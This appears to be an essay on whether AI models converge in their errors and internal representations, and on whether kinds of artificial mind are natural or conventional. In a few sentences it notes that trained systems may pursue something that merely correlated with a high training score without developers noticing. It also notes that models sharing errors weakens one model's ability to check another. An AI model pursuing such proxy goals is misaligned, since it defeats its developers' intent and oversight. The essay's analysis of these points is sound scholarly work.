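Researchers compare systems by their outputs, their errors and their internal representations. Even unrelated systems will agree to some extent on all three. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, both will be right on about 81% of the questions, so they will agree on at least that many.

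*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

Internal representations are harder to compare. Each layer of a network turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, but the lists in two networks may differ in length, and the first number in one has no particular connection with the first number in the other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by comparing relations between items. Within one network, the similarity of items i and j is K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, where f(x) is the list for item x and the brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. One can then find each item's ten nearest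 neighbours in both networks. If three of the ten neighbours of a beagle photograph are the same in both, the photograph scores 0.3, and the networks' overall score is the average for all the items. With 1,024 items, two unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 1%.

### Family trees from short continuations

In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) compared language models using a method geneticists use to compare populations. They treated the opening of a text as a gene, and each way a model might continue it as a variant of that gene. Their standard setting uses 128 openings from mathematical texts or computer code, with 32 continuations of each. Models divide text into pieces differently, so they compared only the first four characters of each continuation.

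The similarity of two models is S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²), where P₁ and P₂ are the models' probabilities for a given continuation and the sums cover all continuations of all openings. If there is only one opening, and the first model continues it with "cats" 75% of the time and "dogs" 25% of the time while the second does the reverse, then S is 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. The distance between two models is −log S, which is about 0.51 in this example. A standard algorithm then builds a tree from the distances.

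The team first tried this on five models whose makers had disclosed their descent from Mistral 7B, a French model. The method recovered the true tree when it used the mathematical openings. Five models can form 105 possible trees if every ancestor has two branches, so this was unlikely to be luck. The method got the branches right with the code openings but put the root in the wrong place.

The full study covered 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and the method mostly grouped them into their known families. But it mixed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models together in the tree, although they come from different organisations, probably because each was trained on its own version of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The method therefore can't reliably distinguish shared ancestry from similar training data.

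Distances between models also predicted benchmark scores for families left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.68. This may not be an effect of descent, since a mathematical text has few good continuations and good models may produce similar ones. The subliminal learning experiments are clearer evidence that lineage matters, because preferences passed much more easily between closely related models.

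### The same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that models' errors are substantially correlated, and more so for more accurate models, on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other by Stanford. The correlated benchmark scores that suggested a general factor did not establish this, because two models can have the same score and miss different questions. Shared errors also limit how well one model can check another, since the check will miss any mistake that both make.

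Shared training text could explain why separately built models choose the same wrong answers, since models trained on the same false claim may repeat it. But some wrong options would tempt anyone, including people who had never read the same book.

Errors in the answer key could also produce the link with accuracy. Suppose a test's key marks a wrong answer as correct on 20 questions, and all the models give the right answer to those questions. Suppose also that on the other questions, two models that are both wrong give the same answer a third of the time.

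| Pair of models | Both marked wrong | Because of the key | Same answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 320 | 20 | 120 | 37.5% |
| Stronger | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60% |

The stronger pair appears to share far more errors, but the whole difference comes from questions that both models got right and that were marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key. Checking the key by hand for questions on which strong models are marked wrong together would show how much this matters in practice.

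*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that different language models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended prompts, and that this could harm human creativity in the long run. Its main example was the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", where it reported that responses fell into two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this result with several methods, including labelling what each response compared time to. None of the methods supported the two clusters.

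They also object that the original study used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a soup recipe, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the reported similarity to this effect, though they find that some remains. They also made the responses more varied just by changing the prompt, so at least part of the sameness reflects what models tend to write rather than a limit on what they can write. They leave open whether the hivemind is real. Many people who have never met would presumably also compare time to a river, so a good next step would be to give them the same prompts.

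### Are networks converging on one picture of the world?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims that neural networks trained on different data and for different goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues named it after Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should end up with a similar model of that world.

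Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks represented images in similar ways, while weaker models varied more. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that the vision models also represented as similar. The researchers suggest that training on more tasks makes models more alike because fewer representations work well for all of those tasks. They accept that convergence may be incomplete when the inputs carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

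In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that network size had inflated some of the evidence for similarity. Larger networks usually represent each item as a longer list of numbers. When such lists are random and very long, all the items are about equally far apart, so two unrelated networks can have similar tables of distances. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, which gives more chances of a lucky match.

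To correct for this, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold, τ, at the score that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceeded. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. For example, if s is 0.4 and τ is 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.2.

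They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and calculated how closely similarity followed the language model's ability:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are closest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

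The models became more similar in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. The 204 pairs reuse models from only three families of language models and five families of vision models, so they amount to far fewer than 204 independent tests.

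Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the wider agreement, because it calibrates a maximum over layers. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.5 by chance, and another scores 0.45 when chance would give it only 0.1. The first pair sets the threshold for both, so the correction discards the real similarity in the second. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the competing measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so a contrast between them is hard to interpret.

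*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) goes further and suggests that the apparent alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. Such correlations do not explain the agreement about neighbours well, because it survived the shuffling. But shuffling rules out only chance, not a similarity that both models inherited from people, who decided what to photograph and how to describe it. CLIP models, which learn from images together with text, aligned most closely with language models, as expected if human descriptions were part of the cause. Vision models that learn from images alone also showed some alignment, though people took most of those photographs too.

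*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that nobody agrees on what the models are converging to. It adds that the models alone are unlikely to explain the alignment fully, because it also depends on the data used to test them. For example, if half the test pictures showed dogs and the other half aeroplanes, any competent model would separate the two groups, so even models that differ in other ways would look alike on that test.

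### Comparisons with brains

If networks converge on the structure of the world, and brains represent that structure too, networks should also become more like brains as they improve. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from this that models should align more closely with brain data if they are larger, are trained on a broader set of tasks, or handle several types of input, such as text and images.

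In a typical study, people read or listen to a text while a scanner records their brain activity. Researchers give a model the same text, fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the model's internal activity, and test the formula on new text. They need new text because a formula with 1,000 adjustable weights can usually fit 500 recordings perfectly even if its inputs are random. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that such formulas can still exaggerate how similar a model is to the brain, and that the choice of measure can change which model seems most similar.

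A language model also learns from sentences that people wrote, so some of its similarity to human brains could come from those sentences. Vision is a clearer case. Huh and colleagues point out that artificial and biological vision systems both commonly contain detectors for edges at particular angles. Almost any scene has edges, so the artificial networks' detectors probably don't result from what people choose to photograph. This is good evidence of convergence across substrates, but only for an early stage of vision.

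### A workspace in a language model

A recent finding concerns a much larger part of a mind's organisation, its shared "workspace". According to global workspace theory, specialised systems in the brain do most of its processing separately, but a small amount of information enters the workspace and becomes available to all of them. This is the information a person can talk about and reason with.

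Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, where the research was done. They began by looking for internal activity that disposes the model to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

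which is the average effect of a small change in that layer's activity at position t on the final layer's activity at the same or a later position, t′. They averaged over 1,000 texts to find general dispositions rather than the effects of one context. This gave them a direction in the model's activity for each word in its vocabulary. The "J-space" consists of combinations of a few of these directions.

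The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, but it had a disproportionate effect. In one experiment, the model thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and the researchers replaced its internal representation with that of another item. Swapping only the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. An equally strong swap of the part outside it did so 5% of the time, even though that part made up about 93% of the representation.

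Other experiments distinguished reasoning from routine processing. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French but could still continue it in Spanish. Suppressing the strongest contents of the J-space left the model fluent and hardly affected simple classification. Heavy suppression reduced its accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions almost to zero.

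The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired this work. In their invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they suggest that brains and machines may converge on a workspace as a universal solution to the problem of flexible processing. They also describe important differences. Loops between brain regions sustain the human workspace, while the model's activity passes forward through its layers. People can hold about three or four items in mind, whereas the J-space has about 25 active words at a time, though these seem to express only about six ideas.

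The theory also predicts that information enters the workspace suddenly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving the model a blend of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but a little over a third of the way through the network, the activity switched sharply to one country or the other. They don't claim this is the same process as in the brain.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind partially replicated the finding on an openly available model, so it doesn't depend entirely on Anthropic's own tests. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes his replication.

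None of this establishes convergence. People write about what they can put into words, so a model trained to predict their writing might learn to separate reportable thoughts from everything else because people do. The workspace was present before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant, so that training can't be its only source. But by then the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text.

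### How to separate convergence from ancestry

Biologists face the same problem with animals. Humans and octopuses both have eyes with a lens that focuses light on a retina, but their last common ancestor had at most very simple light-sensitive organs. The two lineages evolved this kind of eye separately. The nerve fibres in a human eye run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they pass through it, while those in an octopus eye run behind it. But both animals inherited some of the same genes for building eyes, so their eyes are not completely independent inventions.

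An equivalent test for the workspace would vary the training data and the task separately. Some systems would learn from human text, and others from a simulated world with no human language or behaviour in it. Within each group, some would do tasks that require them to reuse intermediate results in many different ways, and others would do tasks that they could solve by fixed routines. The two explanations make different predictions:

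| Training data | Flexible task | Routine task |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Both predict a workspace | Only ancestry predicts one |
| Nothing from humans | Only convergence predicts one | Neither predicts one |

The most informative system to study would be one that learned a flexible task without human data. AlphaZero comes fairly close because it learned chess from its own games, but chess may be too narrow to need a workspace. Researchers would also need to adapt the method for finding the J-space, which relies on the words a model might say. For a system that produces moves or signals, they could look for activity that makes it more likely to produce particular moves or signals.

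The systems should also use different network designs and training methods, or a workspace found in all of them might only reflect their shared design or training. Researchers would also have to count independent origins rather than systems. Biologists count the wings of a thousand bat species as one origin, because the bats inherited them from a common ancestor. Similarly, twenty language models trained on the same web pages may provide little more evidence of convergence than one.

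## Are the kinds of artificial mind discovered or invented?

Chemistry suggests that people need not have invented the kinds into which AI systems fall, even though they built every system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) treats rutherfordium as a good candidate for a natural kind, although all known samples are synthetic. Scientists made the atoms but could not choose how quickly they would decay.

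The philosopher André Kukla distinguished three ways something can depend on people. The dependence is material if people produce the thing, as with the synthetic element rutherfordium. It is causal if believing something helps to make it true, as when customers start a bank run because they expect one. It is constitutive if the fact consists in a convention, such as which side of the road people may legally drive on. All AI systems depend on people materially, but this leaves open whether their kinds also depend on belief or convention.

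### What would make a kind real?

Essentialists hold that each kind has an essence, a property or set of properties shared by all its members and by nothing else. The usual example is gold, whose essence is having the atomic number 79. Some essentialists add that one kind cannot shade into another. For example, chlorine atoms have 17 protons and argon atoms have 18, and no atom has a number in between.

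The origins of minds do not meet this condition, because there can be intermediate cases between them. Suppose engineers choose each change to a network's weights by calculation with probability p, and otherwise by random variation and selection. The network is trained if p is 1 and evolved if p is 0, but p can take any value in between.

Some philosophers also require that when two kinds overlap, one contains the other, as a genus contains its species. "Evolved" and "digital" overlap because the maze robot's controller is both. But neither contains the other, since animals are not digital and the hand-written chess program did not evolve. By this rule, at most one of the two labels could name a natural kind.

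Richard Boyd's account is less demanding. He holds that a kind is a family of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together, though no single property has to be present in every member. Biological species are his main example. Among humans, for example, extreme height remains rare partly because the conditions that cause it also cause serious illness, so extremely tall people have fewer children.

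For AI systems, competition might be such a mechanism. A chatbot that wrote fluently but ignored instructions would soon lose its customers, so fluency and the ability to follow instructions would usually occur together.

The philosopher Carl Craver objects that someone has to decide when two mechanisms are of the same kind. Adjusting weights to predict text and adjusting them to win games could count as one mechanism, in which case language models and AlphaZero may belong to the same kind, or as two, in which case "trained" covers at least two kinds. Matthew Slater avoids the problem by dropping the mechanism and requiring only that a kind's properties stay together reliably enough to support inferences.

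Khalidi (2015) argues in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* that a natural kind has core properties that cause its other, derivative properties. Gold's core properties are its atomic number and a narrow range of mass numbers, which together cause its density, melting point and other properties. The causal links can be loose, so a kind can have fuzzy boundaries. On this account, identifying a kind of mind would require finding a feature that causes others, not just a list of features that happen to occur together.

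### Cognition as a cluster

Buckner, in *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, applies Boyd's approach to part of the mind. He lists eight abilities that psychologists test for to tell whether an animal's behaviour is cognitive or comes from something simpler, such as conditioning. The abilities are responding to context, learning new problems quickly, sorting things into classes, grasping abstract relations, combining different senses, suppressing a learned response, ordering items along a scale, and forming expectations.

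To test whether an animal can put items in order, experimenters reward it for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. They then offer it B and D, which it has never seen together. Each was the right choice in one pair and the wrong choice in another, so simple conditioning gives the animal no reason to prefer either. If it reliably chooses B, it has apparently put the items in order.

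An animal can lack some of these abilities and still count as cognitive, but having just one is not enough. For example, many animals learn very quickly to avoid a taste that was followed by nausea, but this fast learning works only for a narrow range of cues.

Buckner also requires that at least one shared causal mechanism explain why the abilities occur together. He admits that the tests provide little direct evidence of such a mechanism, since most research groups specialise in one or two of them. He turns to neuroscience instead and considers two possible mechanisms, one based on particular brain regions and the other on distributed networks.

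Suppose a language model passed suitable versions of all eight tests. Whether it belonged to the kind would still depend on how abstractly one describes the mechanism, which is the sort of decision that worries Craver. It would not belong if the mechanism consists of particular brain regions, but it might if the mechanism is a way of organising a network, which could exist in silicon as well as in tissue.

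The learning thermostat is a mind in the working sense, but it would have almost none of the eight abilities. The working sense is useful for comparing very different systems but is a worse candidate for a natural kind than Buckner's narrower notion of cognition.

### What artefacts are for

Many philosophers doubt that artefacts form real kinds. We usually sort artefacts by function, but a function such as seating one person doesn't determine what a chair is made of or how it is built. It is also unclear whether a folded chair, which nobody can sit on, still has that function.

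Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues that AI systems form real kinds. He starts from an account by Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, on which artefacts with the same function belong to the same kind. On this account, two members of a kind count as the same artefact if they share an operational principle (how the parts work together) and a normal configuration (the standard arrangement of the parts). Aeroplanes and rockets, for example, are both flying artefacts but work on different principles.

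This account does not fit AI systems well because they rarely have a standard arrangement of parts, developers keep retraining them, and what counts as working correctly varies from place to place. Ferrario therefore replaces the last two conditions with trustworthiness. Each system has a set of commitments, such as a minimum accuracy or a limit on false alarms, and a level, τ(t), for how well it meets them at time t. Two systems are identical at a given time if they have the same function, commitments and level.

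In Ferrario's simplest example, τ is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is at least 70% but below 90%, and 0 if it is lower. Two systems with accuracies of 91% and 99% then count as identical, but systems with accuracies of 89.9% and 90.1% do not. He accepts that such identity depends on the norms of the society that uses the systems.

Another of his examples involves two parcel-sorting machines that run different neural networks but meet their commitments equally well. They are identical as sorting machines, which might be all that a customer cares about. But an engineer who studied how one machine handled an oddly shaped parcel could not assume the other would handle it the same way. A clear rule for sameness is therefore not enough to support predictions.

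The law sometimes needs a rule for when two AI systems count as the same. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, so someone has to decide whether an updated system is still the same one. Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same.

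He describes a vendor that offers airports two equally accurate face-recognition systems, one of which is faster and much more expensive. The authorities consider them the same because passengers have to queue anyway, but the vendor disagrees. Further study of the software would not settle the disagreement, which is about whether speed is part of what the system is for.

Other theories of artefacts give the maker's intentions a larger role. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, argues that artefact kinds depend on human beliefs and intentions, and that this protects us from some kinds of ignorance and error about them. Someone who writes a chess program by hand, for instance, could hardly be wrong that it is a chess program.

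Training weakens this protection. Someone who tried to make a coin collector and produced one of the CoinRun agents would know what they had meant to make but be wrong about what it did. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) also argues that advanced AI systems are composites whose parts can themselves be complete artefacts, and so are not simple artefacts with a single imposed end.

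### Putting the labels to the test

We can compare labels by their projectibility without first choosing between these theories. In Khalidi's version, one property is projectible relative to another if we can legitimately infer the second from the first. If a stone is an emerald, we can infer that it is green but not that it is oval. Inferences that only repeat a definition don't count, such as the inference that dirt is unwanted, which is arguably just what "dirt" means.

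Khalidi thinks that every natural kind must be projectible, meaning that it must support predictions, but that this may not be enough. Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, goes further and equates a kind's naturalness with its degree of projectibility. On both views, a label that supports no predictions does not name a natural kind.

We also have to check whether a label predicts a property only because it overlaps with another label. Suppose there are ten silicon machines. Eight are digital, and their owners can copy them exactly. The other two are circuits like Adrian Thompson's, which nobody can copy reliably. "Silicon-based" then predicts exact copying 80% of the time and "digital" predicts it every time, so once we know that a machine is digital, learning that it is made of silicon doesn't improve the prediction.

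"Silicon-based" therefore doesn't pick out a good kind of mind, although silicon is a good chemical kind. "Digital" is much better, and comes close to the structure Khalidi describes. A digital machine stores information in a few clearly separated states, so small disturbances don't turn one into another. This core property makes it possible to copy a mind exactly, pause it and restart it elsewhere. These are very reliable predictions to make about a digital mind, but none concerns what it knows or wants.

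"Evolved" has a similar problem. Much of what people expect of an evolved mind, such as a need for sleep, comes from studying Earth's animals, which share ancestors as well as a history of selection. The maze robots also evolved, but they don't sleep. We can still expect an evolved system to tend to do whatever helped its ancestors through selection, but this is close to what "evolved" means. The label supports few other predictions unless one adds what selection favored, as Bostrom did for his intelligent alien.

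"Trained" is a little more informative. A system is trained if an automatic procedure adjusted its weights to improve a score. From this alone we can predict that the system may pursue something that merely went along with a high score in training, and that its developers may not notice until circumstances change. The same is true of evolved networks, so the prediction may depend on the broader category of systems produced by automatic search. I would call "trained" a modest kind. Knowing that a system was trained is much like knowing that a car is second-hand, which is a reason to look for hidden faults but doesn't show which ones to expect.

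"Emulated" is harder to judge because nobody has emulated a human brain. If psychologists discovered a new visual illusion in 2060, an emulation of a person made in 2050 should fall for it. That would be a useful prediction, but it relies on the emulation copying a human, and an emulated fly might see nothing odd. Knowing only that a mind is emulated tells us little about its psychology, because that depends on the original. "Emulated human" could be the most projectible category here, since almost everything known about human psychology would apply to its members.

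"Superhuman" fails the test. A system that is superhuman at chess will probably beat the next person it plays, but that prediction barely goes beyond the definition. Stockfish and AlphaFold were both superhuman on Google DeepMind's ladder, yet a chess engine and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins have little else in common. A chess program could also stop being superhuman without changing at all, if people became good enough at chess.

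Being superhuman is a functional property, meaning that it concerns what a system does, not how it does it. Buckner (2015), in *Functional kinds*, argues that when we treat functional properties as kinds in their own right, we learn less from our explanations about what would have happened in other circumstances. Guala, in *Social Kinds*, defends the special case of kinds that combine several functions. He thinks these can support inferences even between societies with unrelated histories. His argument is about social science, but it suggests that "superhuman at a thousand different tasks" would be more informative than "superhuman at chess", because fewer designs could do all thousand.

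Of these labels, "large language model" currently gives the best basis for generalizing from some members to others. The term refers to a large network trained to predict text. To a substantial extent, models from different companies choose the same wrong answers and place similar items near each other, although the definition does not imply that they will. These similarities plausibly arise because developers use overlapping collections of text, copy one another's methods and compete for the same customers.

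This makes large language models a reasonable example of a kind in Boyd's sense. They resemble a species more than a chemical element, because many of their shared properties depend on a particular history. A network of the same design trained on an alien civilisation's writing might have few of those properties. The kind's boundaries are also becoming less clear as developers add images, tools and training on tasks, so a generalisation established for the models of 2023 needs checking before anyone applies it to later ones.

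### The case for convention

Conventionalists deny that such categories follow natural divisions. The weak version is that the classifications we actually use are unlikely to be natural, and the strong version is that there are no natural divisions to follow. The differences between digital and non-digital machines count against the strong version. The weak version is more plausible for AI, and there are three main arguments for it.

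Categories of AI systems follow engineering fashion, with finer divisions in the areas that attract money and researchers. Someone classifying AI systems in the early 1980s would have needed many classes for hand-written programs and perhaps only one for neural networks. Someone doing it today would need the reverse.

Designers can also combine traits almost at will. They can copy an evolved controller's weights into a program by hand, or connect living neurons to a learning algorithm. John Locke thought that genuine species would have gaps between them, and that the smooth gradations we observe show that our categories are conventional. A gap between two kinds of AI is not much of a natural boundary if it exists only because nobody has funded a system in between.

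The third argument is that labels change what people build. The philosopher Ian Hacking described "interactive kinds", categories whose members are affected by what people believe about the category. He called this a looping effect. One of his examples is multiple personality disorder, where the belief that such a kind of person existed helped to produce cases. With AI systems, the loop can run through developers, who see how others classify their models and change the models in response.

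Suppose that reviewers call a model a "strong reasoner" if it scores at least 80% on a set of puzzles, and that the first models to qualify also solve about 75% of unfamiliar puzzles. Laboratories then train models on puzzles like those in the test, and the next models to qualify solve only 50% of unfamiliar puzzles. More models now have the label, but it is a much weaker guide to what they can do.

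A loop can also work the other way, with the label helping to create a real cluster. If every laboratory seeking the label adopted the same training method, their models might become more alike in ways that the test did not measure, and the label would predict more than it did at first.

A category that people constructed can still have real members. Hacking makes this point by comparing child abuse with satanic ritual abuse. Paediatricians in Denver introduced the category of child abuse in 1961, and investigators found many real cases. In the 1990s, a British inquiry found no evidence for any of the reported cases of satanic ritual abuse.

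### A line at 10²⁵ operations

Regulators sometimes need a convention whether or not there is a natural boundary. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a category for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A provider can contest this by arguing that its model does not pose such a risk, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold or change it.

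A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations used in training as six times the number of weights times the number of pieces of text processed. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 16 trillion pieces would need about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ line. Training it on 17 trillion pieces would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the line, but the extra trillion pieces would probably not make it a new kind of mind.

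The threshold for training operations can still be useful, like a speed limit. Driving at 31 miles an hour is the same kind of activity as driving at 29, but drivers and police need to know where the limit is. A developer can estimate a model's training operations before training begins, whereas most capability tests require a working model, and their results depend on the harness (the software used to run the model).

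The category even supports some predictions about its members, since models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, but this relation changes over time. If a better training method halves the computation needed for a given level of ability, a model just below the threshold can do what used to take twice as much computation. A fixed threshold would mark a different level of ability each year, which is a good reason to let officials revise it.

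### What designers cannot choose

Realists can reply that designers have less freedom than conventionalists suggest. A refrigerator is an artefact with an obvious purpose, but it gives off more heat than it takes from its contents, whatever its designer intends. The philosopher E. J. Lowe argued that complex machines such as clocks and engines are good candidates for real kinds because their parts work together under engineering laws, much as an organism's parts work together under biological ones.

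Similar limits apply to minds. No program could converse well about whatever comes up just by looking up a stored reply to everything the other person might have said so far. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible sequences of 100 words. Even if only one in 10^200 of these made sense, the program would need 10^200 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A machine that converses this well must therefore work out most of its replies from patterns it has stored more compactly.

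Learning from examples also has limits. If a system has to learn a rule that gives a yes-or-no verdict from 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible cases. After 1,000 different examples, more than a million cases remain, and for each of them exactly half of the rules that fit the examples give the verdict "yes". A learner can do better than guessing only if it prefers some rules to others, and it will make mistakes wherever its preference is wrong. The agents that learned to find a yellow line, and then usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, had such a preference. Any mind that generalises from limited experience will have one, whatever its origin or substrate.

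*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) goes much further and lists 23 structural constraints on any general intelligence, whatever it runs on. One is that its symbols must be connected to things in the world and not only to other symbols. Bakshi calls the list a map of candidates and acknowledges that human intelligence is the only example we have. With only one example, it is very hard to distinguish what general intelligence requires from what people merely happen to have.

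The two counting arguments need no examples, but they exclude only extreme designs, such as a conversational program that looks everything up. They show that some boundaries in the space of possible minds do not depend on us, though not that "trained" or "superhuman" marks one of them.

### Several real classifications

The philosopher John Dupré holds that the world contains countless real similarities and differences, and that people with different interests can reasonably sort things in different ways. This view, which he calls promiscuous realism, rejects both the idea of a single natural classification and the idea that classification is mere convention. For example, a florist counts calla lilies as lilies, while a botanist puts them outside the genus *Lilium*. Neither is mistaken, because each classification is based on similarities that the flowers really have.

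This kind of pluralism fits minds well. An engineer planning backups needs to know whether a system is digital. An auditor judging whether one model will catch another's mistakes needs to know both models' lineage, and an employer hiring an emulation would want to know whose brain it came from. These classifications cut across one another, as one would expect if Khalidi is right that a category is projectible only relative to particular properties.

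The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty argues that accounts as liberal as this end up as conventionalism, since our interests seem to decide which kinds there are. But our interests decide only which questions we ask. An owner who wants to back up a culture of neurons cannot make that possible by reclassifying it as digital.

Some interests would also be shared by a wider range of minds than others. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, proposes that natural kinds are the categories that would serve both us and a wide range of agents with different aims and cognitive abilities. The account is anti-realist because it defines kinds by their usefulness, but it explains why some categories seem more objective than others. Alien engineers would probably need a word for "digital", since anyone who builds minds has reasons to care whether they can be copied. They would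 find "large language model" useful if they were studying the systems now on Earth. They would have little use for "superhuman" unless they were interested in humans, and they would not have chosen 10²⁵ as a threshold if they counted in base eight.
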